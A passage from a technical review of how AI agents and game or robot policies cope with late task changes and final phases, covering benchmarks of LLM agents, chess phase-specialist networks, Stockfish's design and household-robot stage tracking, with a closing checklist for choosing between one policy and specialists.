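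These results don't show that strong agents handle late changes worse than weak ones, because the score of an agent that averages 5% can't drop much. The scores also mix the effect of the change with the agent's ability to finish from each point without it. A better measure would be the share of successful unchanged continuations that also succeed after the change, calculated separately for early and late points. Huang and colleagues define this measure for each point, but their comparison of early and late changes uses only the paired score.

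"Late" also has a narrow meaning here. The nine points at which the task can change all fall before the first action in a reference solution that depends on the change, so even the latest change leaves the reference solution with no work to redo. If the tested agents followed similar routes, their late losses would come mostly from failing to notice the change or failing to drop a plan. But the points are set by the number of actions, and an agent that works quickly may already have taken actions that depend on the change.

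### Users who revise or complete their requests

In 165 web tasks, Zou and colleagues also varied when users added, corrected or withdrew part of a request. The update arrived 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the agent's original run. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks with the earliest update and 57% with the latest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42%.

With 165 tasks, if the early and late results were independent, the standard error of each gap would be about 5 points, so neither trend is certain. Opus may have benefited from knowing the website better by the time a late update arrived. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse as updates come later, but their published table contains identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four positions, even for individual websites. At least one set was probably copied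 by mistake, so that conclusion needs checking.

In their baseline runs, the agent never received the update but still had to satisfy the final request. Opus succeeded in 14% of these runs, so the update was usually necessary. The runs don't measure how well Opus would have done had it known the full request from the start.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from a task and supplied it at one of five points, at the outset, or never. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two kinds of detail. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use various tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs.

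| Missing detail | From the outset | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source or location, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source or location, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

A late explanation of the goal was useless in MCP-Atlas but still valuable in SWE-Bench Pro. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted a CSV file, but the models chose another format by default. They had already finished when they learned the user's preference, 90% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that supplying details after the midpoint does more harm than never supplying them, but the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this.

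Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The agent never receives an instruction that it later has to abandon, so the experiment tests missing information rather than a change of task. Still, it shows why an agent should ask about an unclear goal before starting. When Gulati and colleagues let models ask questions in a separate set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, but its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through.

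Gulati and colleagues also measured how much work had become unnecessary by the time the detail arrived. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent didn't take rose from 0% at the first point to 22% at the last. This is an upper limit on waste, because some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

Benchmarks with several rounds of requests are harder to interpret. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents passed 43.2% of requests to extend a program in rounds 1 to 3, but only 17.2% from round 7 onward. For corrections, the pass rate fell from 31.9% to 14.9%. Later rounds build on more code and more past mistakes, so these drops may not be due to timing alone. The gap between extensions and corrections also shrank from 11.3 to 2.3 percentage points, so the results don't suggest that changing existing requirements becomes especially difficult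 late in a task.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) is better designed for that question. Agents start from the same code and must meet the same final requirements, but some receive all of them at once and others receive them in stages. To turn this into a late-change test, an evaluator would also need to start an agent from the half-finished code and give it the full requirements.

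### Changes within a run in reinforcement learning

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that reinforcement learning researchers distinguish changes between runs from changes within a run, and smooth changes from abrupt ones. A late-change test usually makes an abrupt change within a run. An agent that adapts well between runs may still fail this test because it cannot start again.

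Memory can help an agent recover without a restart. *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (2026) describes a controller for dynamics that change abruptly during a run, such as the way a robot responds to its motors. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier steps. Only a simple output layer keeps learning, so the controller can adjust without overwriting the rest of the network.

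A common alternative is to vary the dynamics during training. The echo state paper argues that this depends on choosing the right range in advance, so an agent may fail when a change falls outside that range. The paper's results show whether the controller can follow a change, but not whether late changes are harder than early ones.

In some experiments, the agent knows when the task changes, so it doesn't need to detect the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) includes one such experiment, set in an endless simulated world where the wind and the strength of the agent's actions change every 100 steps. Success there would show that the agent can adapt to a change, but not that it can notice one by itself.

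An agent can also learn to expect a change at a particular time. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), two objects swapped their rewards every 250 runs. The researchers trained an additional reward signal over many repetitions of this schedule. A few runs before each swap, the signal began to penalise the agent for choosing the object it currently preferred. The agent's choices became more varied, and it adapted quickly after the swap.

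That swap came between runs, but the same shortcut could invalidate a test that changes the task late in a run. If every training run changes at step 80, an agent may learn to prepare for step 80 without learning to detect changes. Training should therefore vary the time of the change and include runs without one, and the final test should use times that the agent hasn't seen. *DynaWeave* (2026) provides training examples for language model agents by pairing unchanged tasks with changed versions and collecting demonstrations of how to adapt.

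### Short budgets and unclear messages

A poor result after a late change may only mean that the agent ran out of time or that the message was confusing. The known-from-the-outset control checks for both by giving a fresh agent the same remaining budget and the new requirement in the same words. If the fresh agent usually succeeds, the budget is large enough and the requirement is clear on its own. The message may still not make clear that the requirement replaces an earlier one, so the evaluator should also try a version that states this directly.

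Giving agents more tokens after the change made only a modest difference in SWE-Shift. Huang and colleagues tested five agents with between half a million and 16 million tokens. Each doubling up to four million raised the paired score by 0.8 to 2.7 points, but going from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3. Even with 16 million tokens, the scores were only 7–12%. In the web tasks, most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the update, and allowing up to 30 added little.

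An evaluator who wants to test the effect of a short budget should reduce the number of steps or tokens rather than tell the agent to hurry. When Wu and colleagues asked models to answer faster, some stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on difficult problems fell by up to 30%.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the agents had missed the change by adding three kinds of help. They first announced the change, then also let the agent look at the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Together these raised the paired score by 6 to 9 points, to between 11% and 17.5%. Removing the old conversation brought the largest gain for four of the five agents.

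Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the old conversation, even when the agent knows about the change. But the researchers removed the conversation only after adding the other two kinds of help, so removing it alone might have a different effect. They also report the gains averaged over all nine points, so it is unclear whether this help reduces the extra loss from late changes.

Removing the old plan from an agent's record may help only because it makes the record shorter. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which search agents received ready-made records of dead ends of different lengths, with records of neutral searches as a control. An evaluator could use a similar control by replacing the old plan with neutral material of the same length. If the agent then succeeds more often, the content of the old plan was doing harm.

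In the same study, some agents were also told that the earlier work was someone else's. One Qwen model changed strategy 8 points less often when told this, the opposite of what attachment to its own work would predict. Telling an agent that another agent made the old plan may therefore not help it abandon that plan.

If an agent misses changes because it follows long plans without checking, a simple remedy is to make it plan fewer steps at a time. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) recommends this for unfamiliar or high-stakes tasks, and longer plans for familiar tasks where mistakes matter less. Frequent replanning requires more calls to the model, so an evaluator should count them. An alternative that uses fewer calls is to have the agent check the current requirements and the state of its work just before any step it can't undo.

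## Choosing between one policy and a specialist for each phase

When tests find a fault in the last phase, an obvious fix is to train another network for that phase and switch to it when the phase begins. Whether this can help depends on whether the agent's input identifies the current phase.

### What one policy can represent

Suppose a rule $\phi$ works out the phase from the current observation $o$, for example by counting the pieces on a chessboard. If $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k$ are the specialists, the rule and the specialists together choose action $a$ with probability

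$$\pi(a \mid o) = \pi_{\phi(o)}(a \mid o).$$

Together, the specialists form a single policy, because they map observations to actions, and a large enough network could represent that policy. Specialists can still do better in practice, but only for reasons to do with training. One network may be too small, may have had too little practice in the phase, or may suffer from interference, as the Montezuma's Revenge agent did.

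If the observation doesn't reveal the phase, a single policy without memory will sometimes choose the wrong action. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes such a case from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots. In a task that involves turning on a radio, the robot's camera images look nearly identical when it lifts the radio and when it puts the radio back. A policy that sees only the current image must use the same action probabilities at both moments, so, like the agent with the hidden clock, it can get both right at most 25% of the time.

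Specialists don't solve this problem, because the rule that chooses between them lacks the same information. The agent needs a memory or an input that tracks the phase, and a single policy can use that too.

### Three chess networks against one

*Checkmating One, by Using Many* (Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues, 2024) compares one chess network with three specialists, one each for the opening, middlegame and endgame. The engine that uses the specialists, M2CTS, searches in AlphaZero's style, but a fixed rule assigns each position in the search to a phase, and that phase's network evaluates it.

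The rule comes from Lichess and looks only at the board:

- A position is an endgame if the two sides together have at most six queens, rooks, bishops and knights.
- Otherwise, it is a middlegame if they have at most ten of these pieces, if either player has fewer than four pieces on their back rank, or if the white and black pieces are closely intermingled.
- All other positions are openings.

In the test games, the middlegame began around move 12 on average and the endgame around move 29. The training set contained 91 million positions from 1.1 million games between strong human players. About a third of the games never reached an endgame, but endgames are long enough that they still made up 32% of the positions.

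Helfenstein and colleagues trained one network on all the positions and three networks of the same design on one phase each. They then measured every network's loss, or prediction error, in every phase:

| Network | Openings | Middlegames | Endgames | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all phases | 0.93 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Opening specialist | 0.92 | 2.40 | 3.24 | 2.26 |
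| Middlegame specialist | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Endgame specialist | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.63 |
| Three specialists, chosen by rule | 0.92 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.22 |

The loss depends almost entirely on the probability the network gave to the human player's move. A loss of 1.35 corresponds to a typical probability of about 26%, a loss of 1.26 to about 28%, and a loss of 3.24 to about 4%.

These losses can be compared within a phase but not between phases, because some phases are easier to predict than others. The single network's higher loss in endgames than in openings therefore doesn't show that it plays endgames worse. A better sign is the gap between the single network and the specialist, which is how far the single network fell short of what the same design could learn from the same games. That gap is largest in endgames, at 0.09, compared with 0.07 in middlegames and 0.01 in openings.

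The table also shows how accurate the rule has to be. If it sometimes sends an endgame position to the wrong specialist, the average loss stays below the single network's as long as the share of such errors is less than

$$\frac{L_{\text{single}} - L_{\text{right}}}{L_{\text{wrong}} - L_{\text{right}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss on endgames. This works out at 32% if the errors go to the middlegame specialist but under 5% if they go to the opening specialist. Confusing neighbouring phases is fairly harmless, which may be why M2CTS can evaluate up to 64 positions together with whichever network suits most of them. Its advantage was no smaller with these large batches than when it evaluated positions one at a time.

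In matches, the three specialists beat the single network by 122 Elo on average, an expected score of about 67%. When each side could examine 3,200 positions per move, the specialists performed 90 Elo above Stockfish 16.1, while the single network performed 35 Elo below it.

To find out where the gain came from, Helfenstein and colleagues replaced the single network with a specialist in one phase at a time. The middlegame and endgame specialists each brought a significant gain, but the opening specialist brought little or no gain and sometimes did slightly worse than the general network. The researchers suspect that the opening positions lacked variety, and that a network trained only on openings learns too little about what those positions lead to.

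These matches don't show whether the endgame specialist is better at finishing won games. In the sample command that Helfenstein and colleagues give for running them, an engine loses once it has rated its own position as at least six pawns behind for five moves in a row. Its opponent can therefore win by reaching a crushing position, without having to deliver mate. A test of finishing would need to start both versions from won endgames and play every game out without stopping it early.

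### When specialists do worse

The advantage depended on having enough data. Helfenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with half the games and with two other network designs:

| Network design | Specialists' lead, all data | Specialists' lead, half the data |
|---|---|---|
| RISEv3.3 | +117 Elo | −110 Elo |
| AlphaVile-Tiny | +36 Elo | −145 Elo |
| AlphaVile-Small | +45 Elo | −139 Elo |

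The margins of error are about 20 Elo, so these reversals are far too large to be chance. With half the games, the single network trained on about 46 million positions, while each specialist trained on 13 to 18 million. Much of what a network learns about chess applies in every phase, and a specialist trained from scratch has to learn all of it from its own smaller set of positions.

The same problem appeared when the networks learned by self-play from random weights. After ten rounds of training, which produced only about 8 million new positions in total, separately trained specialists were about 100 Elo weaker than a single network. Staged training, in which specialists began as copies of a general network and then trained further on their own phases, made them over 100 Elo stronger than the single network. With the large collection of human games, staged training gained 121 Elo, about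 as much as separate training. It is therefore the safer choice when an evaluator doesn't know whether there is enough data.

How Helfenstein and colleagues divided the game also mattered. They tried splitting it by move number into two to five parts with equal amounts of data. Using more parts didn't consistently help, and three parts split by move number did worse than the three Lichess phases. At move 30, one game may have reached a simple rook ending while another still has most of its pieces on the board.

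Time can be an adequate basis for dividing other games into phases. In Pommerman, where players try to eliminate one another with bombs, splitting the game by the number of steps taken or by the distance to the nearest opponent raised the win rate by 5–11%. Splitting it by the number of surviving opponents gave inconsistent results. The test used very small networks and opponents that followed simple fixed rules, so it is weak evidence about stronger agents.

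### Parameters or specialisation

Three networks hold three times as many parameters as one, so the 122 Elo may partly reflect extra capacity. Helfenstein and colleagues didn't test a single network three times as large. Such a network would take longer to evaluate each position, whereas M2CTS uses only one specialist at a time and so gains capacity with little loss of speed. It does need more memory, because all three networks must stay loaded.

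However, capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the three networks for phases split by move number gained less than those for the Lichess phases, even though they had just as many parameters.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to improve endgame performance without a separate specialist. They trained one network on all the positions but gave each endgame position four times the weight of any other. Its loss was 0.93 in openings, 1.50 in middlegames and 1.29 in endgames. In endgames, it achieved about 70% of the specialist's improvement over the ordinary single network, and its loss barely rose in the other phases. Much of the ordinary network's shortfall in endgames therefore seems to come from how little endgames counted in training.

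Lower losses don't always lead to many more wins, though. When Helfenstein and colleagues combined three such networks, one trained for each phase, the gain was only 23 Elo. Raising the weight from four to ten increased the gain to 56. Ranked from best to worst, the four ways of training specialists come in the same order by Elo gain as by middlegame loss, which the fourfold weight didn't improve. Better middlegame play may therefore account for much of the 122 Elo, although four results are too few to be sure.

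### Stockfish's shared network

A network can also specialise only in its final layers. Stockfish has done this since 2021. Chess Engines Diary (2021) reprints the developers' note on the change. All positions pass through the same large first layer, and one of eight small sets of final layers then produces the evaluation. With $n$ pieces on the board, including kings and pawns, the engine uses set number

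$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{4} \right\rfloor,$$

so positions with five to eight pieces share one set and positions with 29 to 32 share another. Because the engine runs only one set for each position, the division costs little or no speed. It also needs less data than three separate networks do, since every position helps to train the first layer.

The announcement of Stockfish 14 describes the new network as able to "specialize for multiple phases of the game". The new version was 21.7 Elo stronger than the old one in very fast games and 5.9 Elo stronger in slower ones. But the change also made the network about twice as large and altered its inputs, so these figures don't show how much the eight sets contributed.

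The old network's evaluations of lopsided positions had been too close to zero, so the update also added a direct path from the pieces to the final evaluation. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, this path helps the network learn about unequal material. Again, nobody reported a separate result for this part. The design has proved popular, and the engine Renegade also has eight outputs for different numbers of pieces.

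Stockfish 16.1 also added a second, smaller network as a specialist for evaluating easily decided positions quickly. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, removed that network and became stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed. This shows that a position can look easy enough for a weaker specialist and still need the better network. It isn't evidence against specialists built for accuracy, because the small network was built for speed.

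### Robots that track the stage of a task

In household tasks, a robot often can't read the phase off its cameras. Larchenko and colleagues, who won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, therefore gave their policy an estimate of the current stage as an extra input. They cut each demonstration into 5 to 15 stages of equal length and trained the network to recognise the stage from the images and the task. Single predictions were unreliable, so a voting rule combined the latest three:

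1. If at least two of the three name the next stage, move forward one stage.
2. If all three name the stage after next, also move forward one stage.
3. If all three name the previous stage, go back one.
4. After any move, discard the old predictions and start again.

In the radio task, the network sometimes predicted stage 9 while the robot was still near the beginning, but the voting rule kept the stage estimate at 2.

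A wrong estimate near the end can make the robot stop too soon. Larchenko and colleagues list finishing early as a common failure and partly blame it on passive stretches at the end of the demonstrations. For the radio task, they added a rule that moves the estimate back two stages if the robot reaches the last stage without having succeeded.

Wu, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *AIRoA-0*, faced the same ambiguity with a robot that has cameras only on its wrists. They defined stages by content, such as filling the first three cells of a parts tray, and had the model predict the current one. The system smooths these predictions with a running average and gives the robot the most likely stage as a written instruction. It averaged 78% on ten tasks, counting partial credit, while the best of four other systems reached 27%. But it differed from those systems in many ways, and neither team measured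 how much stage tracking alone contributed.

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. It describes the system that took second place in the 100-task 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, and compares stages estimated from the cameras with stages taken from a clock. The robot completed 26.9% of runs with the estimates and 25.2% with the clock. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error of this gap would be about 2 percentage points if the runs were independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

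The clock was also inaccurate, because it spread the stages over the full time limit, which was one and a half times as long as people needed on average. A robot working at human speed would have finished a 15-stage task while its clock showed stage 11. If such a large error lowered the score by only 1.7 points, either the policy made little use of the stage on most tasks or the camera estimates were often wrong too. A run without any stage input would help distinguish between these explanations.

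The stage input did matter in one task, assembling gift baskets. He and colleagues fed the policy wrong stages in 2,000 recorded situations and compared its actions with the human demonstrator's. The errors grew most in situations from the final stage. An average over the whole task could hide this, so a test of how well a robot finishes should measure the effect of the stage input separately for the final stage.

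### Specialists or more training

He and colleagues also tested specialists, though for groups of tasks rather than phases. They trained one base policy on all 100 tasks, then added 17 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a frozen network's behaviour. Each adapter served five or six tasks. The researchers put tasks that begin in the same room into different groups, so no adapter had to tell them apart. Success rose from 21.3% to 26.9%, although partial-credit scores fell in three of the 17 groups.

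This 5.6-point gain is too large to be chance, but specialisation may not be its only cause. Training the adapters took about 6,400 GPU-hours on top of the 7,100 used for the base policy, and included additional examples of successful runs. The base policy might also have improved with the same extra training. He and colleagues expect that longer training would have helped it.

Larchenko and colleagues saw this happen in the previous year's competition. During their main training run, they occasionally copied the network and trained the copy on only one or two tasks. Early on, these copies were much better at their tasks than the general network, but it later reached about the same level. They concluded that the general network had been limited mainly by too little training.

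The general network also learned to recover from some mistakes, for instance by picking up objects it had dropped. Networks of the same design trained on a single task never did this. A specialist for the last phase could have a similar weakness if it trains only on endings without mistakes.

Switching between specialists is also risky because one may finish in a position from which the next cannot begin. Rui and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, describe this problem in robot skills that a language model strings together. The rules of chess guarantee that the endgame network receives a legal position of a familiar kind, but a kitchen robot's specialist for placing a cup may receive it at an angle that no demonstration covered.

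### Separate models for planning, doing and checking

Language model agents sometimes divide work by role, with one model to plan, another to act and perhaps a third to check the result. In *Stage by Stage* (2026), GPT-6 Astra directs a robot through long tasks, handing some stages to a learned policy and others to code written for the purpose. With GPT-6 Astra in charge, success averaged 36% with one learned policy and 65% with another, so a strong planner evidently couldn't make up for a weak policy.

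A general model can also do without trained specialists, but it uses a lot of computation and time. He and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-6 Astra controls the robot itself, using notes prepared from demonstrations. With only one attempt at each of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, it succeeded in 37%, compared with about 41% for their own system. The GPT-6 Astra system used over 70 million tokens and more than 400 minutes per task.

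Ganz and colleagues tested coding handovers in which GPT-5.6 Luna took over from the stronger Sol, with only a small loss of accuracy. But both are general models, so the result doesn't show whether training one of them for the last phase would help.

To test that, an evaluator could start from one model and compare four versions with the same token budget:

- the model with a single set of instructions for the whole task
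- the same model with different instructions for planning, acting and checking
- three copies, each trained further on one of these roles
- one copy trained further on the examples for all three roles together

If changing the instructions works as well as training three copies, the model already had the skills and only needed instructions on which to use. If one copy trained on everything matches the three specialists, the gain came from the extra training. Separate weights are worth having only if the three copies beat both alternatives. The checker should also be run on the agent's real final states, including those where the agent wrongly judges that it has finished.

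### How to decide

1. Find where runs stop. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) gives a simple method for household robots. It lists a task's subgoals in order and records the first one that the robot doesn't complete. A completed subgoal stays marked as complete even if the robot later undoes it, so the evaluator should check the final state as well. If stops late in the task are no more common than the difficulty of the subgoals would predict, keep one policy.

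2. See whether the last phase has an exact solution. If it does, look-up is the most reliable choice, provided that it also gives a measure of progress. Chess engines can use a tablebase once seven pieces remain. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a fixed script that runs the required tests and sends the result to the right repository. It covers only the situations that its author foresaw, so the agent still needs a policy for the rest.

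3. Check whether the agent's input reveals the phase. Train a classifier to predict the phase from that input, and test it on the agent's own runs. The stage classifier that Larchenko and colleagues built was about 99% accurate on its training data but still made erratic predictions in use. Then run the agent with no phase input, with the true phase and with the predicted phase. If the true phase helps, add a phase input or a memory. If the predicted phase helps much less, improve the tracking before changing the policy.

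4. Give the single policy more practice in the weak phase, either by training for longer or by giving that phase more weight. Measure its performance in every phase before and after, as in the chess table. If the weak phase improves and the others hold steady, one policy is enough.

5. If the other phases get worse, or the weak phase stops improving, train a specialist from a copy of the general network. Compare it with the general network after the same amount of extra training on all phases, and with a larger general network if there is enough memory. Choose the specialist if it finishes more often than both from the same late states. Training it from scratch makes sense only with a great deal of data. In chess, 26 to 36 million positions per phase were enough, and half as many were not.

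6. Test the switch in complete runs, and play them to their real end. If the specialist finishes from saved states but often fails just after taking over, train it on the states that the general policy actually leaves behind. If it fails because the switch comes too early or too late, adjust the rule that triggers it.
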